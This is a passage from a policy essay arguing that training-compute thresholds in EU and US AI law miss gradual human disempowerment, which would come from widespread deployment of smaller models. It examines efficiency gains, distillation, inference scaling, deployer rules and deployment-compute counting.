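| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | Not published | Over 10^25 if above 16 trillion tokens |

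DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too close to the 10^25 threshold to classify. Its main training run falls 3 percent short, and later refinement, which also counts, could easily make up the difference. Given the Commission's 30 percent margin, DeepSeek could probably defend a figure on either side.

Kimi K3 is almost certainly above the threshold. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used (Wallstreetcn, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*), but if it used 30.5 trillion, as it did for K2.5, K3's training took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is also above the threshold because it has the same base with more post-training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The leading open-weight model of late 2026 is therefore above the threshold, unlike DeepSeek R1, which led in early 2025.

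Models a little behind the leading ones may still be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of six fully open models (unrelated to Moonshot's K2), the largest of which has 23 billion active parameters. Training that model to 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 72 trillion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Yet in its developers' own tests, it ranks first or second on most coding and agentic benchmarks (tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps) against four open-weight models released around the same time. One of the four is GLM-5.2, the second-best open-weight model in the summer of 2026. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51.1 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compared with 57.1 for K3 and 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leader.

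On that index, K3 was less than three points behind the best closed model. Models below 10^25 FLOP presumably lag further behind, though nobody seems to have measured their lag separately.

For closed models, only outside estimates of training compute are available. Epoch AI judges from their small size alone that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 5.0 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It has low confidence in the first figure and less in the second.

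### More efficient training

Better methods let a developer get more from the same computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over K2, which came out a year earlier. If that pace held, an ability that at first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two and a half years later, because 2.5^2.5 is close to ten. A fixed threshold would then delay when models below it gain a given ability, but would not prevent it.

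Developers can use the gain to make stronger models instead of cheaper ones. Moonshot did this by more than tripling the number of active parameters.

Small models have also improved quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard. For each date, he calculated the 25th-percentile size of the models that beat a given average score on six benchmarks. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

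Puri admits that high scores do not necessarily mean useful models, since many people suspect developers of tuning their models to the tests. A score of 35 percent is also well below the 52 percent that the best model on the leaderboard reached. The newest Llama models in his comparison date from December 2024, so the trend may have changed since. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, so a developer who makes a model ten times smaller but trains it on three times as many tokens cuts its training compute only by a factor of about three.

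Small models fall far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Puri counts models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as low-compute, and a model of that size would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. He cites an experiment in which open models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. The threshold may therefore be far above the compute needed to influence opinion.

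Much of the recent gain in efficiency comes from reasoning training, in which a model practises problems whose answers a computer can check and learns to work through them at length. In an essay written with Google DeepMind policy writers, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77 percent, though the added training probably used less than a tenth of the original training compute. Part of the improvement comes from o1's longer answers. R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, went from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition after training that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model, DeepSeek-V3. This brings the total to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

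This could change as developers do more reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the compute spent on it grew about tenfold every three to five months, and the European rule counts all of that compute. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), K3.1 Pro scored about 11 points higher than K3 on the Artificial Analysis index without any new pre-training, but Moonshot had to greatly increase its post-training compute to achieve this.

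### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model learns only from which word came next. In distillation, a smaller "student" model also learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to all the other words, so each example carries more information. A company that can only query a rival's model usually can't see these probabilities and has to train on the written answers.

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Meta later used Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, to train the smaller ones. Epoch estimates that Behemoth's training took 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and under the Commission's guidelines none of that compute counts toward a student model's total.

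How much distillation can improve a model is disputed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether Chinese and open-model companies can use it to stay close to richer rivals. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* attributes some of K3's strength to distillation from Claude, but nowhere near all of it, and judges K3 about as good as expected for its size. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also distilled its own models by training nine specialised teachers, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and merging them into one model.

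Distilled models have so far come after the larger models they were trained to imitate, and Epoch AI expects the newest capabilities to keep appearing where companies spend the most compute. That is a good reason to watch large models if the danger comes from a new capability, but it is less reassuring about a benefits office, which needs a model that reads claims well and doesn't need the most capable one.

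### More computation at run time

A finished model can also do better if it has more computation for each answer. It can reason for longer, or write many answers and pick the best. Comparing this with training, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × the increase at run time.

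A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation per answer gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It should perform like a model trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The research he draws on gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for the 0.7 factor, so the result could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

Ord stresses that the rule has limits. Many methods reach a plateau after which more computation does not help, though developers have been raising those plateaus quickly. More computation helps most where someone can check the solution, as in mathematics and programming, or where people would also need a long time to think.

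*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini at its highest setting. Its testers had it write a batch of solutions, combine groups of them into better ones, and repeat. Training a model of that size would take only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, even on 36 trillion tokens. But o3-mini was itself probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so both models in this comparison are small. A more telling example is DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, which beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although Goemans and colleagues consider Gemini 3 the better model overall.

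Cost matters more for run-time scaling than for the other two routes, because the user pays again for every answer. If an answer normally costs one cent, using ten thousand times the computation could cost up to a hundred dollars. That is cheap for a mathematical proof, but it is more than the cost per file of a caseworker who handles nine files a day. Extreme run-time scaling is therefore more useful for a few difficult tasks than for the routine work relevant to gradual disempowerment. But doubling the number of tokens, as in DeepSeek's case, is affordable almost anywhere.

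### What organisations choose

Some companies run real work on open-weight models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to DoorDash's chief technology officer. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent. Both cases predate K3. K2.6 was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because if it kept K2's 32 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens in total to pass that level.

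Two companies are enough to show that adoption is happening, but too few to estimate its share of the market. Since the release of K3, a firm that uses a leading Chinese open-weight model may well be using one above the threshold.

The DoorDash officer's phrase suggests that simple tasks go to cheap models and the rest to expensive ones. If this is common, systems below the thresholds may do a large amount of work but make few of the most important decisions.

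Price explains some of this. According to Huxiu's comparison, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $12 on K3.1 Pro and $0.75 at off-peak rates on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash or MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. How much this sixteenfold difference matters depends on volume. If each of the benefits office's 100,000 yearly claims takes 20,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to answer, K3.1 Pro would cost six cents per claim, or $6,000 a year, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A Flash model would do the same work for a few hundred dollars. Both sums are small compared with one caseworker's salary, so the office has little financial reason to choose the weaker model.

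A social network that checks a billion posts a day, at 500 tokens each, would pay a million dollars a day just to have K3.1 Pro read them. Price therefore pushes high-volume work towards small models. Confidentiality can also favour small models where volumes are low, since a ministry may want to keep claimants' records on its own computers. Two of the smaller models in *K2-Horizon*, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, were designed for customers who want to host an assistant themselves.

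There is at least as good evidence that widely used models are above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was above it. GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT for more than a year, so a very large part of the public's early experience of AI came from a model that the European rule covers. Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-priced model that many programmers used for coding agents, was also above the threshold.

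Customers also moved towards a larger model when Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. Demand was so strong that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers temporarily. Its annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion by August, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Huxiu. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts K3's price with R1's heavy discount. Revenue overstates the use of expensive models, because a dollar buys far fewer tokens from them, but these figures still give little sign that customers were moving to cheaper AI.

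### Systems that only sort and score

Many consequential decisions involve no language model. Lenders have long used statistical models to score borrowers, and websites use recommendation engines to choose which posts or articles each visitor sees. Puri notes that recommendation engines were already among the largest workloads in the world's data centres in 2019.

The training compute of a simple scoring model is tiny. Take a lender that fits a model with 200 parameters to ten million past loans and goes through the records a hundred times. Six operations per parameter per loan come to

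6 × 200 × 10^7 × 100 = 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP.

A single A100 chip at full speed could do that computation in four thousandths of a second. The European threshold is about eight trillion times higher. Recommendation engines are far larger than this, but Epoch AI's search for models above 10^25 FLOP found only language and video models, and none in image generation, audio, biology or game playing.

Small systems of this kind can do serious damage. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model's part was limited, though, because officials decided the cases and applied a law that demanded full repayment for small mistakes.

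Credit scores and risk models are good evidence that a system needs hardly any compute to affect people's lives, but they do little to support the case for gradual disempowerment. A scoring model can rank loan applicants, but it cannot answer their letters, argue with a regulator or run the bank. Models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are more relevant because they can attempt all of these tasks and companies can run them cheaply.

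### How many decisions are at stake

Nobody can say what share of consequential decisions sub-threshold systems make. AI companies rarely publish how their customers' requests divide among models, and one product may use several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, ChatGPT switched people to a smaller "mini" version once they reached a usage limit. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to tell the developer how it uses the model. Employers and lenders seldom disclose which model a screening tool uses or how often their staff overrule it.

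Even with full records, the measured use of sub-threshold systems would depend on what is counted. Suppose that in one country on one day, a small recommendation engine arranges a billion news feeds, a chatbot above the threshold answers ten million questions, and benefits offices using Kimi K2.5 decide 400 claims. Sub-threshold systems produce 99 percent of these outputs and make 100 percent of the decisions that settle someone's income. If the next day the offices replace K2.5 with K3, which is above the threshold, the second share drops to zero, but claimants have as much say as before.

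## The argument that training thresholds miss this risk, and the replies

The argument that thresholds miss gradual disempowerment generalises from cases like the benefits offices' switch from Kimi K2.5 to K3, which brings the developer new legal duties in Europe and leaves claimants where they were. It has five premises:

1. Legal thresholds sort models by the operations spent on training them, and the extra duties fall on the company that did the training. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all work this way.
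2. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through the combined effect of many ordinary uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues hold this, and Christiano described something close to it in 2019.
3. Models below the thresholds can do much of the work involved, and organisations will use them for it. Hooker and Puri defend the claim about ability in general terms. The claim about use has fewer defenders and less evidence.
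4. Nobody can tell from tests of a single model what will happen when many organisations deploy it. Goemans and colleagues hold this.
5. No other rule catches what the thresholds miss. van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, comes near to saying so when she warns that harmful systems below a threshold could escape scrutiny.

If all five are true, people could lose a great deal of influence while every AI company complied fully with its threshold duties.

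No single author appears to have made this argument in full. Kulveit and colleagues were not writing about compute thresholds. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and GovAI, worry mainly about dangerous capabilities and want to keep rules on individual models. Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, comes closest, but she writes about discrimination and unjust decisions. Loss of human influence is a separate problem, because a benefits system could treat every claimant fairly even if nobody were able to change how it works.

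The first four premises support only the modest conclusion that training compute is a poor guide to how much influence people are losing. The conclusion that the law as a whole would let this loss go unnoticed also depends on the fifth premise, and it would give a legislator more reason to worry.

### From capability to use

Early critics objected to the thresholds for a different reason. In the spring of 2024, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made an economic argument against them. Some American banking rules apply only to banks above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Developers, by contrast, already try to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

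Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fuller case that July in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that compute tracks risk and argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Llama had about a twenty-second of Falcon's parameters but took about a fifth of the training compute, because it was trained on more data. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used 15 trillion, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. A fivefold reduction in compute within a year is still enough to make a fixed threshold outdated.

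Governor Gavin Newsom of California took up the criticism when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold.

This dispute was about which models are capable. Gradual disempowerment raises a further difficulty, because even a perfect measure of capability would leave out how people use a model. Van der Geest made this argument in 2025. She imagines a government that screens asylum applications with a small language model, so that someone could lose protection or the chance to reunite with their family. The danger comes from the stakes of the decision and the lack of human oversight, and would be the same if the model were ten times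 larger. She also gives a real example, the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

### Four mismatches

A threshold applies to one model at a time, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen to a society. Goemans and colleagues use "diffusion effects" to mean what results when many AI systems are widely used and interact. They argue that diffusion can produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict from the model alone. Their first example is a monoculture, in which one or a few models become so common that a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Their second is a cascading failure, in which AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets set off errors that lead to more errors.

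Testing the model doesn't help, as a simple example shows. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten buy the same scoring model, the chance is one in ten. A test of the model would find a 10 percent error rate in both cases, because it doesn't measure how many lenders use the model. An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can almost certainly borrow from another in the first case, but has nowhere else to go in the second.

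Goemans and colleagues do not discuss gradual disempowerment, and people could lose influence to many different systems that share no flaw and never fail. But their reasoning still applies, because a model's test results do not show how many lenders have bought it or how many offices have dismissed their caseworkers. Goemans and colleagues also think the effects of diffusion are hard to forecast, because even the current situation is difficult to establish.

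Timing is a second difficulty. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and much of the testing takes place before release. The imaginary benefits office described earlier had done nothing irreversible by then, and going back became hard only after ten years. Goemans and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models also calls for monitoring after release, which narrows this gap a little. Providers may learn about misuse and malfunctions this way, but they are unlikely to learn that an office using their model no longer has any caseworkers.

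Training compute also doesn't measure how many workers AI replaces. The benefits office cut its staff from fifty to five. If 200 offices did the same, 9,000 caseworkers would lose their jobs. All 200 could run copies of one model, so the training compute would still be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company used the same amount of compute to train a model that nobody bought, total training compute would double, but no more workers would be replaced.

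Finally, the duties fall on the model's developer, which did not make the decision. The managers of the benefits office chose to drop the caseworkers' signature, and the developer may never have heard of them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors, but not the benefits office.

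### Two kinds of error

A measure can differ from its target in all these ways and still be useful if it rises when the target does. If organisations always gave the most work to the largest models, a training threshold would happen to pick out the right models.

It makes mistakes in both directions:

| | Widely deployed | Barely deployed |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25 FLOP** | GPT-4o, for over a year the standard model in ChatGPT: covered | A large model that few customers buy: false alarm |
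| **Below 10^25 FLOP** | DeepSeek R1, whose app topped download charts in January 2025: missed | A university's experimental model: rightly left alone |

These count as mistakes only if the aim is to detect gradual disempowerment. A large model with few customers might help one of them make a weapon, so a legislator worried about weapons would want it covered. Breadth of use is only a rough measure of lost influence, since a student who asks R1 for help with an essay gives up very little influence. A better table would sort systems by how much work and authority they take over from people, but nobody has the data for one.

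### What the thresholds were for

Defenders of thresholds can accept everything so far. Transformer argues that thresholds exist to find "anticipated" risks, dangerous capabilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, such as the ability to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler's idea of an initial filter fits this purpose. If tests showed that a whole generation of models was harmless, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. Transformer concedes that thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and nonconsensual sexual imagery, which need other remedies.

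The AI Act largely supports this view. Article 3(65), in the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The definition also mentions effects on society as a whole, but an office that replaces staff with a middling model is not relying on high-impact capabilities. Recommendations on the institute's page about the code of practice ask the Commission to narrow the scope further by stating that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

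Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address "loss of human control", which is on the official list of risks. This item is less relevant than it sounds, because in the code of practice it refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The managers of the benefits office can shut down their software whenever they like, but they couldn't process any claims the next morning.

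This reply refutes any version of the argument that calls the thresholds defective. It does not show that another rule addresses gradual disempowerment, and supporters of thresholds don't generally claim that it does. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, considers training compute a workable way to identify the frontier but adds that good regulation must also manage the risks of non-frontier AI.

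### Regulating the source

Cheap models mostly come after expensive ones with similar abilities, so even if a benefits office uses a model below the threshold, a larger model probably did the same work first. The larger model's developer would have had to meet the stricter duties, so regulating the largest models might be enough.

Whether a training threshold is enough depends on what the duties it triggers achieve. Good cybersecurity can stop a rival from stealing a model's parameters, but the rival can still train a smaller model on the original's answers, and open-weight developers give their parameters away. Incident reports cover things that go wrong, so an office that replaces forty-five caseworkers with AI without errors has nothing to report. Adversarial testing could even speed up this replacement, because making a model more accurate and harder to trick removes one reason for keeping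 caseworkers in charge of claims.

Risk assessment is more promising, because it covers risks from a model's use. A provider could test which jobs its model can do without correction and publish the results. If cheap models reached the same level two or three years later, as the efficiency gains Moonshot reports would suggest, ministries and trade unions would have that long to prepare. But the Act does not clearly require such a forecast, and a provider could argue that job losses fall outside the definition of systemic risk. A forecast would help only if ministries or employers acted on it.

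Goemans and colleagues consider a related objection, that what people can build still depends on the underlying model. They accept that many of the best-known results came from models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous things, even if the most capable systems still depend on the largest models. This matters more for gradual disempowerment than for weapons, because a routine job requires only a model good enough to do it.

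### Designating models by their reach

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is another possible answer. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter and the Future of Life Institute, begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, but the last two concern use. One is the number of registered end users. The other is high impact on the EU's internal market because of the model's reach, which the Commission must presume once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

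This only partly gives the critics what they want, because passing 10,000 business users settles just one criterion. A recital, or explanatory passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for an "overall assessment" of all the criteria. A provider could also object that systemic risk must by definition be specific to high-impact capabilities, however many customers the provider has. The annex's wording, "capabilities or an impact", favours the Commission, but it is hard to guess how a court would reconcile it with the definition.

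The number of registered business users is a poor measure of how far a model reduces human influence. Ten thousand bakeries that use a model to translate their menus would meet the criterion, while a ministry that uses one to decide a million pension claims counts as a single user. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers need not register with the provider, so every benefits office in Europe could use Kimi K2.5 without adding to the count.

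Another criterion in Annex XIII, which includes a model's autonomy and access to tools, may prove more useful. The European Commission's AI Act service desk says these can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, though it calls its views preliminary. But autonomy in this sense is a capability of the model, while delegated authority also depends on what an office allows its software to do, and Annex XIII has no criterion for that.

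There appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model under these criteria, though that does not prove it hasn't. Supervision is also still at an early stage. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also has few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise these models by 2030, more than four times the number in the evaluation unit when enforcement began.

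Designation could move a model like DeepSeek R1 out of the "missed" box in the table, but it would impose the same duties on the same kind of company, the developer, and would not restore any caseworker's old job.

### Rules on how organisations use AI

The most persuasive reply is that the thresholds are only one part of the law. According to the European Parliament's research service, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose. The rules for systems do not depend on training compute. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, scoring credit and screening job applicants. The benefits office's system would therefore be high-risk however much compute was used to train its model.

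The Council of the EU lists the main requirements for high-risk systems as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Oversight is the most relevant here. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer's duty applies to the benefits office itself, and both duties concern who has authority over decisions. They therefore answer the complaint about which party the law binds and part of the complaint about what it measures.

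However, most of these rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Steptoe, the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. For sixteen months, the EU can fine the developer of a very large model but cannot enforce the high-risk rules against an office that uses a small model to decide claims.

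Data protection law already offers some protection. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions, such as when national law permits such decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An office therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the final decision.

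These rules would probably have made some difference to the benefits office, because an inspector could object that a caseworker with ninety files a day has no real chance to overrule the software. But the Act sets no limit on files per person, and it does not require that overseers ever change a decision. If the software were accurate and the five remaining caseworkers well trained, the office could reasonably argue that it complied. The oversight rules would not have stopped it from dismissing the other forty-five.

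Rules that apply case by case are the least able to capture the combined effect of many deployments. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. SpringLex (2024) reproduces the list of required information, which includes contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of impact assessments on fundamental rights and data protection. A researcher could use these entries to count how many benefits offices run the same software. But the list does not include how many decisions a system makes, how often staff overrule it, or how many caseworkers remain.

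Some systems used in high-risk areas may never count as high-risk, because a provider can conclude that its system performs only narrow or procedural tasks. The Commission proposed reducing the registration burden for such providers, according to a summary on IPEX, a document exchange run by European parliaments. Steptoe reports that the final law kept registration but simplified the information required.

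The exemption is sensible for any single system, but several exempt systems together could leave a caseworker with much less to do, because much of her job consists of narrow tasks. One program might sort the post, another copy incomes from payslips and a third tidy up the letters. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so a program that assessed the claimants themselves would normally remain high-risk.

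The list of high-risk uses also leaves out large parts of life, such as writing news, making films and running companies. ITM (2025) explains that the Commission must review the list every year and can change it. But Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only in areas already on the list, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A slow change in who makes a society's decisions would not easily meet that test.

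Responsibility for supervision is also split. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act gives the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office supervises the organisations using those systems only if they belong to the same company as the provider. National authorities generally supervise the other deployers. Each authority can examine its own cases, but apparently none is responsible for assessing all the cases together.

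Goemans and colleagues suggest two further kinds of rule for diffusion effects. One would apply to whole organisations, including their internal policies and risk management. The other would cover delegation to AI agents, for example by restricting what an agent can access or giving it a unique identifier. Rules on delegation address the worry about gradual disempowerment more directly than any rule based on training compute. But Goemans and colleagues admit that rules for organisations are hard to apply where responsibility is spread among many parties, and a change involving thousands of separate employers and ministries would be an extreme case.

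### Lowering the threshold

A simpler remedy would be to lower the threshold until it covered these systems. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a slightly lower one would cover the four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Covering the imaginary lender's scoring model would require a threshold so low that a laptop could reach it in seconds.

Puri studied a similar question about deliberate misuse. He estimated how much computation it would take to carry out disinformation, fraud, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. He compared this with the computation needed for ordinary work, namely recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training recommendation engines. Every ordinary workload needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. A single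 biomedical experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

Puri's figures cover the computation needed to carry out these activities but not the training of every model involved, so they cannot show where a training threshold should be. But the problem he found is worse for gradual disempowerment. A fraud campaign and a protein experiment are at least different activities, whereas replacing caseworkers and helping them can involve identical calculations, as in the benefits office, and no threshold, however low, could separate the two.

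A low threshold also covers more of the industry over time, but raising it has a drawback too, according to Hyperdimensional, because smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Hooker and van der Geest would both let thresholds change with the technology. This would address the complaint about capability, but the threshold would rise as the largest models grew, leaving more ordinary systems below it and making it more likely to miss a gradual loss of human influence.

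The systems analyst Donella Meadows gave a general reason to expect little from changing a compute threshold. In *Leverage Points* (1999), she ranked twelve places to intervene in a system by effectiveness and put numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards, last. She thought people argue about these numbers a great deal, but that changing them rarely alters how a system behaves. She made an exception for changes large enough to trigger something higher on her list, such as a self-reinforcing process.

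Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would require more developers to test their models, but benefits offices would carry on as before, so it looks like the kind of change Meadows considers weak. She ranks access to information higher. She describes a 1986 American law that made factories disclose their toxic emissions, which fell by 40 percent within a few years although the law did not limit them. By her reasoning, a threshold could matter if crossing it obliged an office to publish how often its staff overrule the software. But such a threshold would work better if it depended on how many decisions the office makes with AI than on how the model was trained.

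### Which premises stand

The account of how thresholds work is correct except on the power of designation, which the Commission seems not to have used. The claim about testing single models is also correct. The example of the ten lenders proves it for some effects of wide deployment, though tests can still show that a model is too weak to replace anyone.

The claim that ordinary uses of AI will add up to a lasting loss of human influence is still a forecast, and nothing about compute thresholds makes it more or less likely.

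In European law, the high-risk rules and data protection law apply to small models and to the organisations that use them, so the premise that no other rule covers the problem is false there. A narrower version of the premise holds, because these rules deal with individual systems and decisions, most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force, and nobody has to assess the combined effect of the separate cases. The gap is wider in two US laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place no duties on deployers.

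Critics have focused mostly on the premise about small models, which is only partly established. These models are good enough for much routine work, but there is little evidence about how often organisations choose them. The argument depends on this premise less than it appears to. If every benefits office in Europe used a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the provider would have to test the model, report incidents and guard the parameters against theft, but the offices could still dismiss their caseworkers.

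## Counting the computation used in deployment

Every benefits office that starts using a model adds to the computation used to run it. Lawmakers could count that computation as well as training compute, or instead of it. Whether such a count would track the loss of human influence depends partly on what it would include and who could supply the numbers.

### What it costs to run a model

The 6ND formula for training has a counterpart for use. A finished model only makes predictions, which take about two operations per active parameter, so inference takes about 2N operations per token. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add the two parts to get a model's lifetime total:

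C_total ≈ 6ND + 2N × D_inf

Here D_inf is the number of tokens the model processes in use.

Take a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and an estimated training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it processes a trillion tokens a day, running it takes

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day.

After about 45 days, running the model has used as much computation as training it did. After about 135 days, running it has used more than 10^25 FLOP, not counting training. The model's legal status in Europe does not change during this time. If the law counted training and use together, the model would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 90 days.

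Training a model takes three times as many operations per token as using it. Whatever its number of parameters, a model's deployment therefore uses more computation than its training did once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens.

The 2N rule is less accurate for long texts. A language model also relates each token to the ones before it, a step called attention, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate at

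2 × layers × attention width × context length

operations per token. Suppose the example model has 60 layers and an attention width of 7,000. With 1,000 tokens of preceding text, attention adds about 1 percent to the cost of each token. With 100,000 tokens, it adds 8.4 × 10^10 operations, which more than doubles the cost.

Caching has the opposite effect. Providers can store the results of processing a text, so that reading it again takes much less computation. An AI agent that rereads a long file at every step may use an enormous number of tokens, but multiplying them all by 2N would overstate the computation.

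The number of operations is also a poor guide to how much money or energy is used. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that chips usually run further below their peak speed when running a finished model than when training one, and that developers often store a finished model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

### How much large providers process

A trillion tokens a day is modest for a large provider. In Google's *Q3 earnings call* of October 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. By May 2026 the figure was over 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is more than 100 trillion a day. If all of it ran on a model with 37 billion active parameters, Google would be using nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

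Much of this traffic comes through Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40 percent in three months and up from 7 billion a year earlier.

Google has also published at least one count for a single model. Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens between its launch on 18 November and 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Google has not disclosed how many active parameters Neon has. If it has 50 billion, processing those tokens would have taken 10^25 FLOP.

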